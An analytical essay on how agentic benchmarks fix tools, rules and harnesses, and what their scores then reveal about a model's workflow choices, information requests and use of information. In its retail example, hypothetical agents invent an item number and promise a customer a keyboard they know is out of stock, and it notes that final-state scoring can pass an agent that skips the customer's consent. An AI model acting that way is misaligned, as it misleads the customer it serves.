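# Fixed tools and fixed rules in agentic benchmarks: what they show about how a model decides to work

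## What does an agentic benchmark fix, and what does it leave to the model?

An agentic benchmark tests a language model by having it take several actions in an environment to finish a task, and scoring the actions or their outcome. The environment can be a folder of files, a company database, a website, a game or a simulated person. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 such benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. They counted a benchmark as agentic if the system works in an interactive environment and alternates between observing and acting, which excludes tests where a model reads a question and writes one answer.

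Benchmark designers usually choose the tools and write the rules before the model starts. Critics argue that the score then measures how well the model works within them, but not whether it could choose a way of working, decide what it needs to find out, or use what it has found. How much this criticism applies to a given benchmark depends on how much that benchmark fixes, which varies a good deal.

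### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or cancel an order. A second program, called the harness or scaffold, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and a description of each function it may call, including the function's name, inputs and output. This set of functions is the tool interface. The model then produces either a message or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs. The harness parses the call, runs the function on the environment, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until something ends it. The full record of messages, calls and results is the trace.

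Many tasks add a simulated user, played by another language model. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes how turns work in these tasks. A message passes the turn to the other party, but a party that calls a tool keeps the turn and is the only one to see the result. The protocol consists of rules like these, the limits on a run and the scoring method.

### Who sets each part

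The benchmark author writes the task instructions, and the person running the test often adds general ones through the harness. The model receives both as a single text. The author normally provides the tool interface too, but can hide part of it and leave the model to discover that part.

A benchmark can fix the order of the steps or leave some or all of it to the model. Its author can write out every step, state only a few conditions (check this before you do that), or give only a goal and let the model choose the order.

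The benchmark's author decides what information exists in the environment, the tester can decide how the model gets access to it, and the model decides what to look up. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* is a version of a customer-service benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. In its banking tasks, a setting lets the tester give the model a keyword search over the bank's documents, paste all of them into the prompt, or withhold them. The tasks are the same under all three options, but only the keyword search lets the model decide what to look for.

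The budget is the limit on steps, questions, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or money. It is mostly up to the tester, who has a practical reason to set one because a single run of the 50 or so airline tasks with a small model can use 60 million tokens, according to an estimate in Inspect Evals. The benchmark's public leaderboard stops a conversation at 100 messages, while Inspect Evals sets no limit by default. The model can stop by declaring itself finished, but the simulated user can also end the conversation, and the harness cuts off any run that exceeds the budget.

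A benchmark's author sets its scoring rules, but testers can change them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs a set of 657 office tasks called AutomationBench. It gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but zero for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% under this rule, but the same behavior would score only 41.6% if a task counted only when the model completed every objective without breaking a guardrail.

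### A retail task, step by step

τ-bench (tau-bench), which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024, is a good specimen because its parts are so easy to see. In its retail domain the model plays a shop's support agent. It has fifteen functions. Seven of them change the shop's database, for example by cancelling a pending order or exchanging delivered items, and the others mostly look things up. A written policy tells the model what it must check before it changes anything. The customer is another language model working from a private brief.

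In one task, the brief describes a man who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from an order he has received. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one with no backlight. He wants both exchanges done together. The tested model receives these details only when he mentions them.

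| Point in the run | Settled in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for an exchange | The agent must first find his account, by email address or by name and zip code | How to ask, and what else to ask for in the same message |
| Finding out what he bought | One function returns an order and another returns a product's variants; the agent must check that the order has arrived | Which records to open, and in what order |
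| Picking replacements | A replacement must be another variant of the same product, and in stock | Which variants fit his description |
| The RGB keyboard is out of stock | The customer has a second choice in his brief | Whether to ask him, guess, or drop the keyboard |
| Preparing the exchange | The agent must collect all the items first, settle how he pays any price difference, list the details and obtain a "yes" | When it knows enough to ask for the "yes" |
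| Making the exchange | One function, four inputs, one use per order | The values of the inputs |
| Ending | The simulated customer closes the conversation once he is satisfied | Whether to report success, or to give up and transfer him to a human |

Even a benchmark with a closed list of functions leaves some decisions to the model, but they are small. The policy already identifies the risky moment and prescribes the checks that come before it, so a model that reads the policy carefully has most of its plan.

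After the conversation, the harness runs the task author's stored correct sequence of calls on a clean copy of the database and compares the result with the database the model left behind. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer a particular fact. Keren and colleagues point out that many routes can be correct so long as they reach the target state, and that the check ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Looking something up changes no record, so a model that opens forty product pages before the exchange scores the same as one that opens two. A model that skips the required "yes" but happens to exchange the right items also scores the same. When the agent should refuse the request, the correct final state is the starting state, so even an agent that does nothing can pass. Final-state scoring remains in use. In October, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The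 Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presented Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades the records an agent leaves behind.

The trace records the actions a model took, so researchers can measure how much they vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and compare the sequences of actions in pairs. For each pair, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other and divide by the length of the longer one. They then subtract the average from 1, so a score of 1 means the model took the same actions in the same order every time. The score measures whether a way of working is stable, but a model could perfectly repeat a poor one. The researchers also note that consistency may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

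A task that supplies a command line and a goal leaves more to the model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 such tasks, ranging from software and machine learning to science and hardware. A command line is formally a single tool, but the model can use it to run any installed program or write a new one, so the author's list of functions hardly limits what it can do. The task need not include a policy that says which steps are risky. The model has to work out what files there are, what to try, how to tell whether it worked and when to stop trying. The author still fixes the goal, the contents of the machine, the limits on time and computing power, and the tests that decide success. Those tests can change while the tasks stay the same. Terminal-Bench 4.1 consists of the same 66 tasks with updated checking programs, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page, which also lists the firm's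 other tests. In Artificial Analysis' runs of version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra solved 59.1% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52.0%.

### Three abilities in one score

A workflow decision is a choice about how to do the task: which steps to take, in what order, with which tools, and when to check or stop. An information request is an action meant to learn something, such as a question to the customer, a search or a trial run of some code. Every information request involves a workflow decision, because the model has to decide to make it, but either can go wrong without the other. The model can also get an answer and fail to use it well.

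In the keyboard task, three different failures all leave the wrong database behind and score zero. One model exchanges the thermostat before turning to the keyboard, and the order then no longer accepts an exchange. It had all its facts right but failed at choosing the steps. Another collects both requests but submits a made-up item number without opening the list of keyboards, so it failed to request information. A third opens the list, which shows that the RGB version is out of stock, and promises the customer that version anyway, so it failed to use information it already had. A success is no easier to interpret, because the model may have been following the policy, which requires it to collect all the items before calling the exchange function, rather than choosing that order itself.

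Sierra's later work comes closer to separating the abilities. In March 2026 the company added a banking domain in which the rules and many of the tools are scattered through 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) reports that the best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a first try. When the testers supplied the relevant documents directly, the highest score was about 40%, so difficulty finding documents accounts for some of the failures but clearly not most. The remaining 60% is harder to explain. A model given the right documents must still understand them, put the procedures in order and talk to the customer, so the results don't separate misused information from badly chosen steps.

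### The τ-bench family in 2026

The first τ-bench scores are out of date. In 2024 GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed on average fewer than half of the tasks across the retail and airline domains. In June 2025 Sierra released τ²-bench, which added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools and the agent must talk the customer through using them. Leading models now routinely pass 80% on all three domains. In the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* entry. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, incorporated corrections from outside auditors and added the banking domain and a version for spoken conversation.

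Models that score high on the older domains can still fail other tasks that use the same functions. Keren and colleagues generated new tasks for the tool interfaces of τ²-bench. They sampled unfamiliar sequences of tool calls, built a customer request around each, then made the customer vaguer and less cooperative and planted decoys in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks, depending on the domain, and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' complaint, since a closed list of functions evidently leaves room for tasks that demand more questions and more care. Because the new tasks differ from the old in several ways at once, we can't tell from the drop which of the three abilities failed.

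Banking is the domain in the family that still separates models, and it also leaves the most for them to decide. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The agent has to find some of its tools in the documents and unlock them before it can call them. In Sierra's standard set-up, it also chooses between keyword search, search by meaning and a command line. GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% in Sierra's tests and succeeded on all four tries for 20.6% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded four times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.374 to the fourth power), so it must have been dependable on some tasks and almost always failed on others. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Sierra attributes GPT-5.5's better result to more precise queries. The traces make this plausible, but the two models differ in much besides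 how they search.

Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test itself, lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Models that have to search for the documents now score higher than the best model in March did when it was given them. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with AutomationBench, whose tasks run across several simulated business applications and require the agent to find out which of their functions it needs.

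## What exactly does the argument claim, and does it follow?

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the criticism boldly in *Interactive Benchmarks*, which proposes testing models by letting them ask a limited number of questions or play a game. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they used the survey of related work to explain why existing agentic benchmarks were not enough. They named SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software, and BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, in which it searches the web for answers. They objected that the designers of such benchmarks set the tools and the rules of interaction in advance, so a score shows only how well a model operates within that arrangement.

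Later versions dropped the passage. The introduction now makes the milder complaint that in most benchmarks the model either answers a fixed input or acts in an environment "whose information channels are largely predefined", with limited room to decide what evidence to look for. The survey of related work no longer discusses the three named benchmarks. It covers a game of twenty questions and other multi-turn tests, and criticizes them for not separating the contribution of interaction from other influences, such as a model's prior knowledge of the task.

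The claim of "limited room" is a matter of degree and hard to dispute. The original wording deserves more attention because, if it were right, a buyer could learn nothing from the usual agentic leaderboards about how a model organizes its own work.

### The argument in steps

With its unspoken step filled in, the original argument runs like this:

1. The designers of current agentic benchmarks set the tools and the rules of interaction in advance.
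2. When designers do that, the model no longer decides how to work, what to ask for or how to use the answers.
3. A test cannot show an ability that it gives the model no occasion to use.
4. So scores on current agentic benchmarks do not show whether a model has these abilities.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is close to a truism that a test must give a model occasion to use an ability in order to measure it, but a score can still predict an ability that the test doesn't measure. A spelling test, for example, is decent evidence of how much a child reads, even though it doesn't involve reading a book. If models that carry out a given plan well also tend to plan well, ranking them on prescribed plans would also roughly rank them as planners. Whether they do is an empirical question that the argument doesn't cover.

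The unstated step is weaker. It fails most clearly for the use of information, because the model has to use information itself, whatever tools it is given. The shop agent that promised a keyboard it knew was out of stock had a closed list of functions, and it still failed because it misused what it knew. Its score of zero doesn't identify this failure, because other mistakes also score zero.

That complaint is about mixing several abilities in one score. Leaving an ability out of the test is a separate problem and needs a different fix. Finer scoring, or a comparison between two versions of a task, can separate mixed abilities, but rescoring can't recover a decision the model never made. The March version of *Interactive Benchmarks* conflated the two problems. The later wording about isolating the contribution of interaction concerns only the mixing.

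### Two workflows and two models

A small invented example shows where the critics are right. Suppose a model can fix a bug in two ways. In workflow A it reproduces the bug before it edits anything, and in workflow B it starts editing at once. A succeeds 90% of the time and B 40%, whichever model carries it out. Model X picks A in 80% of its runs and model Y picks A in 30%. If a tester lets both models work as they like, they score:

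- X: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- Y: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

Now the tester changes the protocol to make every model reproduce the bug first. Both models score 90%. The 25-point gap disappears, although neither model has changed, and a company that bought Y because of the tie would discover the gap later.

In general, if workflows A and B have success rates *a* and *b*, and a model picks A in a share *p* of its runs, its score is *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). The gap between two models is then the difference in their *p* multiplied by (*a* − *b*), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A protocol that forces A sets *p* to 1 for every model, so the gap is zero.

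The gap is also zero when *a* equals *b*. If two ways of working earn the same score, models can choose between them very differently and still tie. How many product look-ups to make in τ-bench is a choice of this kind. So giving models a free choice can produce a gap only if the choice affects the score.

A free run doesn't measure choice by itself either. A model Z that always picks A but succeeds only 80% of the time would tie with X at 80%, and a reader couldn't tell from the two scores alone that Z chooses better and executes worse. The forced score is also useful to a firm that will impose workflow A on whatever model it buys, since the firm wants to know that 90% figure.

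The example also assumes that A is the better workflow for every bug, which is rarely true of real work. Suppose instead that A suits half the tasks and B the other half, with the success rates swapped. A model that always recognizes which kind of task it has scores 90%, and a model that picks at random scores 65%. If both must use A, each scores 65%. The protocol then hides the first model's better judgment and lowers its score by 25 points, so a prescribed workflow can understate how well a model would do if it chose its own.

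### What the named benchmarks fix

All of this matters only where a benchmark determines the choice, and the three benchmarks that Yue and colleagues named in March mostly don't.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench in 2023 from 2,294 problem reports filed against twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and must produce a patch, or set of edits. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the project's tests, including those that failed before the real programmers fixed the problem. The benchmark doesn't require any particular tools. In the original experiments, the models had none. A search program selected some files, and the model wrote its patch in a single response. Members of the same group later built a harness with special commands for searching and editing files, and then another that offers little beyond a plain command line.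 Each tester therefore chooses the tools for a run and can change them without changing the benchmark.

The criticism overlooks that SWE-bench gives the model no way to question the person who filed the report, so the model has to guess when the report is ambiguous. OpenAI later paid programmers to check a sample of the tasks and published a cleaned set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. The programmers screened out tasks whose reports were too vague to give a fair test. That made the scores more trustworthy, but it also removed the tasks in which a good engineer would have asked the reporter what they meant.

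BrowseComp, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. The question writers first tried a handful of simple searches to make sure that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. Any browsing system can take part, and a grader compares only its final answer with the stored one. In OpenAI's first results, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of the questions, and Deep Research, a product built on a model that OpenAI had trained for browsing, answered 51.5%. Both had access to the web, so lack of access does not explain GPT-4o's low score. Most of the task is choosing the next query after the obvious ones have failed, so it is strange to fault this benchmark for leaving a model no room to decide what to look for.

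The charge fits DeepSearchQA even less well. Researchers at Google wrote its 900 tasks so that the answer is often a list, and a model has to find every item. The grading penalizes both missing and wrong items, so a model loses points if it stops searching early and leaves items out, or if it pads its list to be safe and adds errors. The designers named deciding when to stop, which is plainly a workflow decision, among the abilities they set out to test.

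The criticism does fit tests built around lists of functions. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began with single requests. In these tasks, the model receives a user's request and descriptions of one or more functions, and it must reply with the right call. A program compares the function's name and inputs with the acceptable answers. The model decides which function fits and, in some tasks, that none of them does. It can't look anything up, and the task ends with its reply, so the test can't show whether it would have checked its work.

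BFCL later added conversations of several turns. Some withhold a needed function or leave out a detail, which tests whether the model notices the gap instead of making something up. But the user's lines are written in advance, so the missing detail arrives in the next line however well or badly the model asked for it. The test can therefore catch a model that fails to stop, but it doesn't show which of two models asks better questions. Newer parts of the leaderboard add web search and memory, which leave the model more choice about how to work, so whether the criticism applies to a BFCL score depends on which part of the benchmark produced it.

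τ-bench falls in between. The shop sets the functions and the policy prescribes some of the checks, yet the model can put any question it likes to the customer, and the customer's reply depends on it.

### A fixed set, a fixed order and fixed content

The phrase "tools and rules of interaction" loosely covers several restrictions, and much of the argument's strength depends on treating them as one. A designer can fix which actions exist, the order in which the model takes them, or what it may ask, and can impose any of these restrictions without the others.

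Fixing the set of actions removes little of a model's choice about how to work. The fifteen functions in τ-bench's retail shop allow 15⁵ = 759,375 different sequences of five calls, even before counting the inputs. Most of these sequences are useless, and picking a good one is the kind of decision the critics care about. Chess also has a fixed list of legal moves, and people still accept it as a test of planning.

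Fixing the order removes much more, as two tests in *Interactive Benchmarks* happen to show. In one, the model must recreate a web page that it can't see, starting from a vague description. In each of twenty rounds it must submit a complete draft of the page and ask one yes-or-no question about the target, so it chooses what to ask but not whether to ask. In the other test, the model reads a short, odd story and must work out the hidden explanation. In each of twenty rounds it can either ask a yes-or-no question or propose a solution, so it has to judge when it knows enough. Both tests have a judge, a limit of twenty rounds and rules that the designers set in advance, but only the puzzle can reveal whether a model asks too little or too much before committing itself.

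Fixing what the model is told is the most severe restriction on information requests. BFCL's scripted conversations do this, because the next message is the same whatever the model says. The story puzzles restrict the form of a question but not its content. The model can ask whether the man was alone, whether he was ill, or any other yes-or-no question, and a good question eliminates far more explanations than a poor one.

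| Benchmark | Which actions exist | Order of actions | What the model may ask or look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The tester decides, often a command line | Open | Anything in the project, but there is nobody to question |
| BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA | The tester decides, normally web search and page reading | Open, including when to stop | Anything on the web, but there is nobody to question |
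| BFCL, single requests | A given list of functions | One reply | Nothing |
| BFCL, scripted conversations | A given list of functions | Open within each turn | Records that the functions can reach; the user's lines never change |
| τ-bench, retail | Fifteen functions and messages | The policy sets some checks | Shop records, and any question to the customer |
| *Interactive Benchmarks*, web pages | Submit a draft and ask a question | Both, every round | Any yes-or-no question about the target |
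| *Interactive Benchmarks*, story puzzles | Ask or answer | Open | Any yes-or-no question |

Yue and colleagues concede much of this about their own work. They list the fixed budget, the judge's four possible replies (yes, no, both or irrelevant) and the compulsory drafts among its limitations, and accept that these may favor models that adapt well to this particular interface. Taken literally, their March argument would rule out their own benchmark, because its designers also set the tools and the rules. The natural defense is that the model still chooses its questions, which is a good defense of BrowseComp too.

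### Seven kinds of action and no instructions

A closed list of actions can still leave a model with decisions to make. The best example is the set of 135 small puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation has published 25 of them and keeps the rest hidden for testing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

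At the benchmark's release, the foundation told the model in its prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to format its reply. Nobody tells the model what the keys do, which object it controls or what counts as winning. The grids contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols that might reveal this. The first level of each game is easy enough to learn from, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

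So the model has to experiment. If it presses a key and a block shifts to the left, that is evidence that it controls the block. If it presses the key again and the block stops against a grey line, the line is probably a wall. Each move provides information as well as being a step in the game, and the model has to decide which uncertainty is worth a move. Although the list of actions is short, a game that offers all of them has 4,102 possible moves per turn, because a click can land on any of 4,096 cells. The foundation wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it tolerated lucky wins on the introductory levels.

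The scoring penalizes careless exploration. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The foundation divides this baseline by the model's action count and squares the result to score the level. With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a model gets a small allowance for beating the baseline. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions, when the level would be worth only 4%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning doesn't lower the score.

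τ-bench's look-ups don't meet this condition, because a wasted search in the shop doesn't lower the score. A wasted experiment in these games does, so the score depends on how well the model decides what to find out. It also depends on other abilities, such as planning. A model that explores well but plans a clumsy route uses too many moves, as does a model that explores badly.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

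When the benchmark was released in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models could solve almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%.

By September the situation had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter. Whatever the benchmark measured at lower scores, it can no longer separate the best models with that set-up.

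OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one setting that retains the model's reasoning and another that compresses old conversation. On one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once its earlier reasoning was retained.

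The headline conclusion of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter supplies memory. It contains no game rules and no advice about what to try, so the model itself chose the experiments that led to the 99.9% score. The case for testing every model in the same harness is a separate matter.

A harness that someone has built with these games in mind is different, because it can turn complete failure into near-perfect play on a particular game. Before release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the whole public set. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation treats this as evidence that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen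 and fail on others, but the example is weaker evidence than that because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked from.

The foundation keeps hand-built harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it. The critics' worry applies better to these harnesses than to the seven permitted actions. The actions took no decisions away from Opus 4.6, but a harness with a strategy written into it may well have done so.

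Entries to the foundation's public competition raise the same doubt. Those systems run offline, on limited hardware, and their builders can prepare them for the games. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then save the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files for later use. The method is excellent, but if Frieder's instructions prescribe it, as the description suggests, the score shows that the model can follow it, not that the model would have thought of it.

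*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) poses a more basic challenge to the counterexample, arguing that success in these games depends on perception rather than planning. A language model may receive the grid as thousands of numbers. If it can't recognize that some of them form a block, it can't decide what to do with the block, and a low score would reveal little about its decisions. This could well be right for weaker models, but it can't explain the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, because the adapter improved the model's memory and not its view of the grid. It also wouldn't restore the original argument, because if poor perception keeps a model from making good decisions, the limit is in the model, and the benchmark still leaves those decisions to it.

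### The version that survives

The remaining argument is narrower and much harder to reject. If a benchmark's design fixes a decision for every model, its scores can't be used to rank models on that decision. This holds for any benchmark, old or new, and doesn't depend on how restrictive benchmarks are in general. Anyone applying it has to name the decision and find out whether the task's author, the person who built the harness or the model makes it.

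Applied this way, the argument can hold for one part of a test and fail for another. SWE-bench can't show which model would have gone back to the person who reported a bug, because that person is absent. But it does let the model decide whether to reproduce the bug first, unless the tester's harness dictates that step. Testers can use DeepSearchQA to rank models on how well they judge when to stop searching, but not BFCL's single requests.

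The two harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest example. Under the Standard harness, a model must decide what to write down, and poor notes can ruin its attempt at the next level. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning automatically, which removes most of that decision. Two models that score close to 100% with the adapter could still differ greatly in how well they keep notes, and only their Standard scores would reflect it.

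## Should the harness be held fixed when models are compared?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points because of the harness. If OpenAI had published only the higher score and a rival lab had run an equally good model in the Standard harness, readers would have mistaken the gap for a difference between the models. Running every model in the same harness would prevent this mistake, and some researchers want the whole field to adopt that as a rule. The rule is in tension with the critics' complaint, because a shared harness may also make some decisions for every model.

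Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, make the fullest case for holding the harness fixed. They start from the problem that when two models run in different harnesses and get different scores, the cause may be the models or the software around them, and repeating the same runs can't separate the two causes. To credit the gap to the model, one therefore has to hold everything else constant.

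### How a harness changes a score

Some of the ways the setup can change a model's score are trivial. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict parser rejects the call and the run may fail, while a lenient parser repairs it and the run continues. The company that hosts the model can matter too. A prompt that works on OpenAI's service may trigger a content filter on Microsoft's Azure, and the benchmark then records this as the model's failure.

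A more substantial difference is how harnesses handle a long task that outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once. One harness drops the oldest messages, while another keeps them in a searchable store. A model that found the key fact early will lose it in the first harness but can retrieve it in the second. BFCL's harness gives the model about 200 words of instructions, which only set the format of the answer. The general-purpose library smolagents gives it about 2,000, including worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning.

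Until recently, few model comparisons held the harness fixed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine agentic benchmarks to study in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their chosen models in the same harness.

### The wind tunnel

Zhu and colleagues compare their proposal to a wind tunnel. Engineers comparing two wings test each one at the same air density, temperature and wind speed, so that only the wing changes. The tunnel doesn't reproduce real flight and isn't expected to.

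Zhu and colleagues distinguish mechanism, which the tester should fix, from task content, which each benchmark's author may vary. Mechanism covers how the harness calls the model, stores the history, presents tools and parses replies. Content covers the tasks, the tools themselves and the environment. Under this rule, τ-bench's shop would keep its fifteen functions and its policy, but the same harness would also run web searches and card games. They recommend smolagents as a starting point for the standard. They would give each release a version number and forbid direct comparison of scores across versions.

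Supporters of a fixed harness don't want companies to stop improving their own harnesses. A person who asks which product works best should test whole products. But Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, can't serve as the common harness, because each company tunes its harness and its models to fit each other. Testing a rival's model in Claude Code would mainly measure how well it works with software designed for another model.

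This is a good point, and it also causes trouble for their own proposal. A harness can suit one model better than another even if nobody designed it that way. A little algebra shows why this matters. Write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

*S*(*m*, *h*) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*h*) + *c*(*m*, *h*),

where *a* is the model's general strength, *b* is the help that the harness gives every model alike, and *c* is the extra gain or loss from this particular pairing. If X and Y both run in *h*, the gap between them is

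*a*(X) − *a*(Y) + *c*(X, *h*) − *c*(Y, *h*).

The common harness has removed *b*, which is an improvement over testing X and Y in different harnesses, but *c* remains. If the pairing effects are small, any reasonable harness will rank the models correctly. If they are large, the tester can change the winner by changing the harness, even though every model gets the same one. Similarly, a wind tunnel that ran at only one speed would rank wings for that speed, and a wing that suits a glider is a poor choice for a jet.

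### UniACE

Some of the same researchers then built a common harness. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks covering 24 domains into it and ran 15 models more than 400,000 times. The harness replaces each benchmark's own prompts, memory and parsing, using prompts from smolagents, but keeps the original success criteria. Each task gets its own copy of the environment, and each agent may take at most 20 steps, where a step is one round of reasoning, action and result.

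Scores moved a long way in both directions from those the benchmarks' makers had published.

| Benchmark and domain | Model | Published score | Score in UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, databases | Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 44.0% |
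| τ-bench, airline | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 85.1% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain on the database tasks is the kind of result the wind-tunnel argument predicts. The original harness required actions in a text format and often failed to parse the model's output, so the old score partly reflected a formatting problem. UniACE uses structured tool calls, which eliminated most of those failures.

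On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o went from leading GPT-3.5-Turbo by 41 points to trailing it by 27. After reading some of the traces, the researchers suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo tends to write short calls that the harness can run immediately, while GPT-4o's wordier output delays the call or breaks the format.

Both are old models, but the newer models that the researchers tried had such problems too, even though companies now train models much more heavily to call tools. Parsing failures made up 37.8% of the failure labels for DeepSeek-V3.2, more than any other category.

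The limit of 20 steps applies to each agent, while the reported averages count the steps of all agents in a run. The τ-bench family has two agents, the support agent and the simulated customer, so a run can reach 40 steps. This explains averages as high as DeepSeek-V3.2's 34.6 on the telecom tasks, but not GPT-3.5-Turbo's 27.0 in AgentBench's card game, where the paper describes no second agent.

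The step limit is very unlikely to have caused the retail reversal, since GPT-4o averaged 9.5 steps there and GPT-3.5-Turbo 8.5. It probably hurt models that work in many small steps. Running out of steps accounts for 32.4% of the failure labels for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A step limit counts as mechanism under the proposed rule, but it affects some models more than others even when it is identical for all of them.

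### What the reversal shows

Few people would conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo is the better shop assistant. UniACE changed more than the harness, since it also has its own simulated customer and uses a language model with a new prompt to judge the conversation. The explanation from the traces, that GPT-4o's wordiness ruined its tool calls, is also shaky. GPT-4o improved and stayed ahead on the airline tasks in the same harness, and it would be odd for wordiness to ruin its tool calls only on the shop tasks.

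On UniACE's retail tasks, Gemini-3-Flash scored 24.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 41.7%, both below GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations older. In UniACE's set-up, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 31.6% and 42.0% on τ²-bench, depending on the domain. Keren and colleagues ran the same model on the benchmark's original tasks and measured between 82% and 94%. Some of the difference may come from the simulated customer and the judge. Even so, the set-up isn't neutral, because it halves a strong model's score and nearly triples a weak one's.

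The reversal therefore supports Zhu and colleagues' premise that the set-up around a model can change its score enormously. But it counts against their conclusion that a common set-up lets testers attribute the remaining gap to the model. In the formula, *c* looks large. The UniACE researchers partly accept this. They make a weaker but better claim than the position paper does, that a shared harness makes its own effects explicit and repeatable without removing them, and that a score belongs to the whole configuration.

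### Decisions inside the mechanism

One task in UniACE shows how a harness can take over part of a model's work. The task, from BFCL's web-search section, is to find the current headmistress of the school that a certain football coach attended. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on it in BFCL's own harness and in UniACE, with the same search tools on the live web. The model began with the same three searches in both. In BFCL's harness it then said it did not know, although its last search had found the coach's name and it had 17 steps left. In UniACE it kept going and found the headmistress after five steps, or eight in a variant that hides the text previews in the search results.

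Several differences could explain this:

- BFCL's instructions offer "I do not know" as an acceptable answer and say nothing about how to search. UniACE's include a worked example with two searches in a row.
- UniACE periodically prompts the model to list what it knows, what is missing and how many steps remain.
- After an error, UniACE tells the model to try again and, if it has retried several times, to try something completely different.
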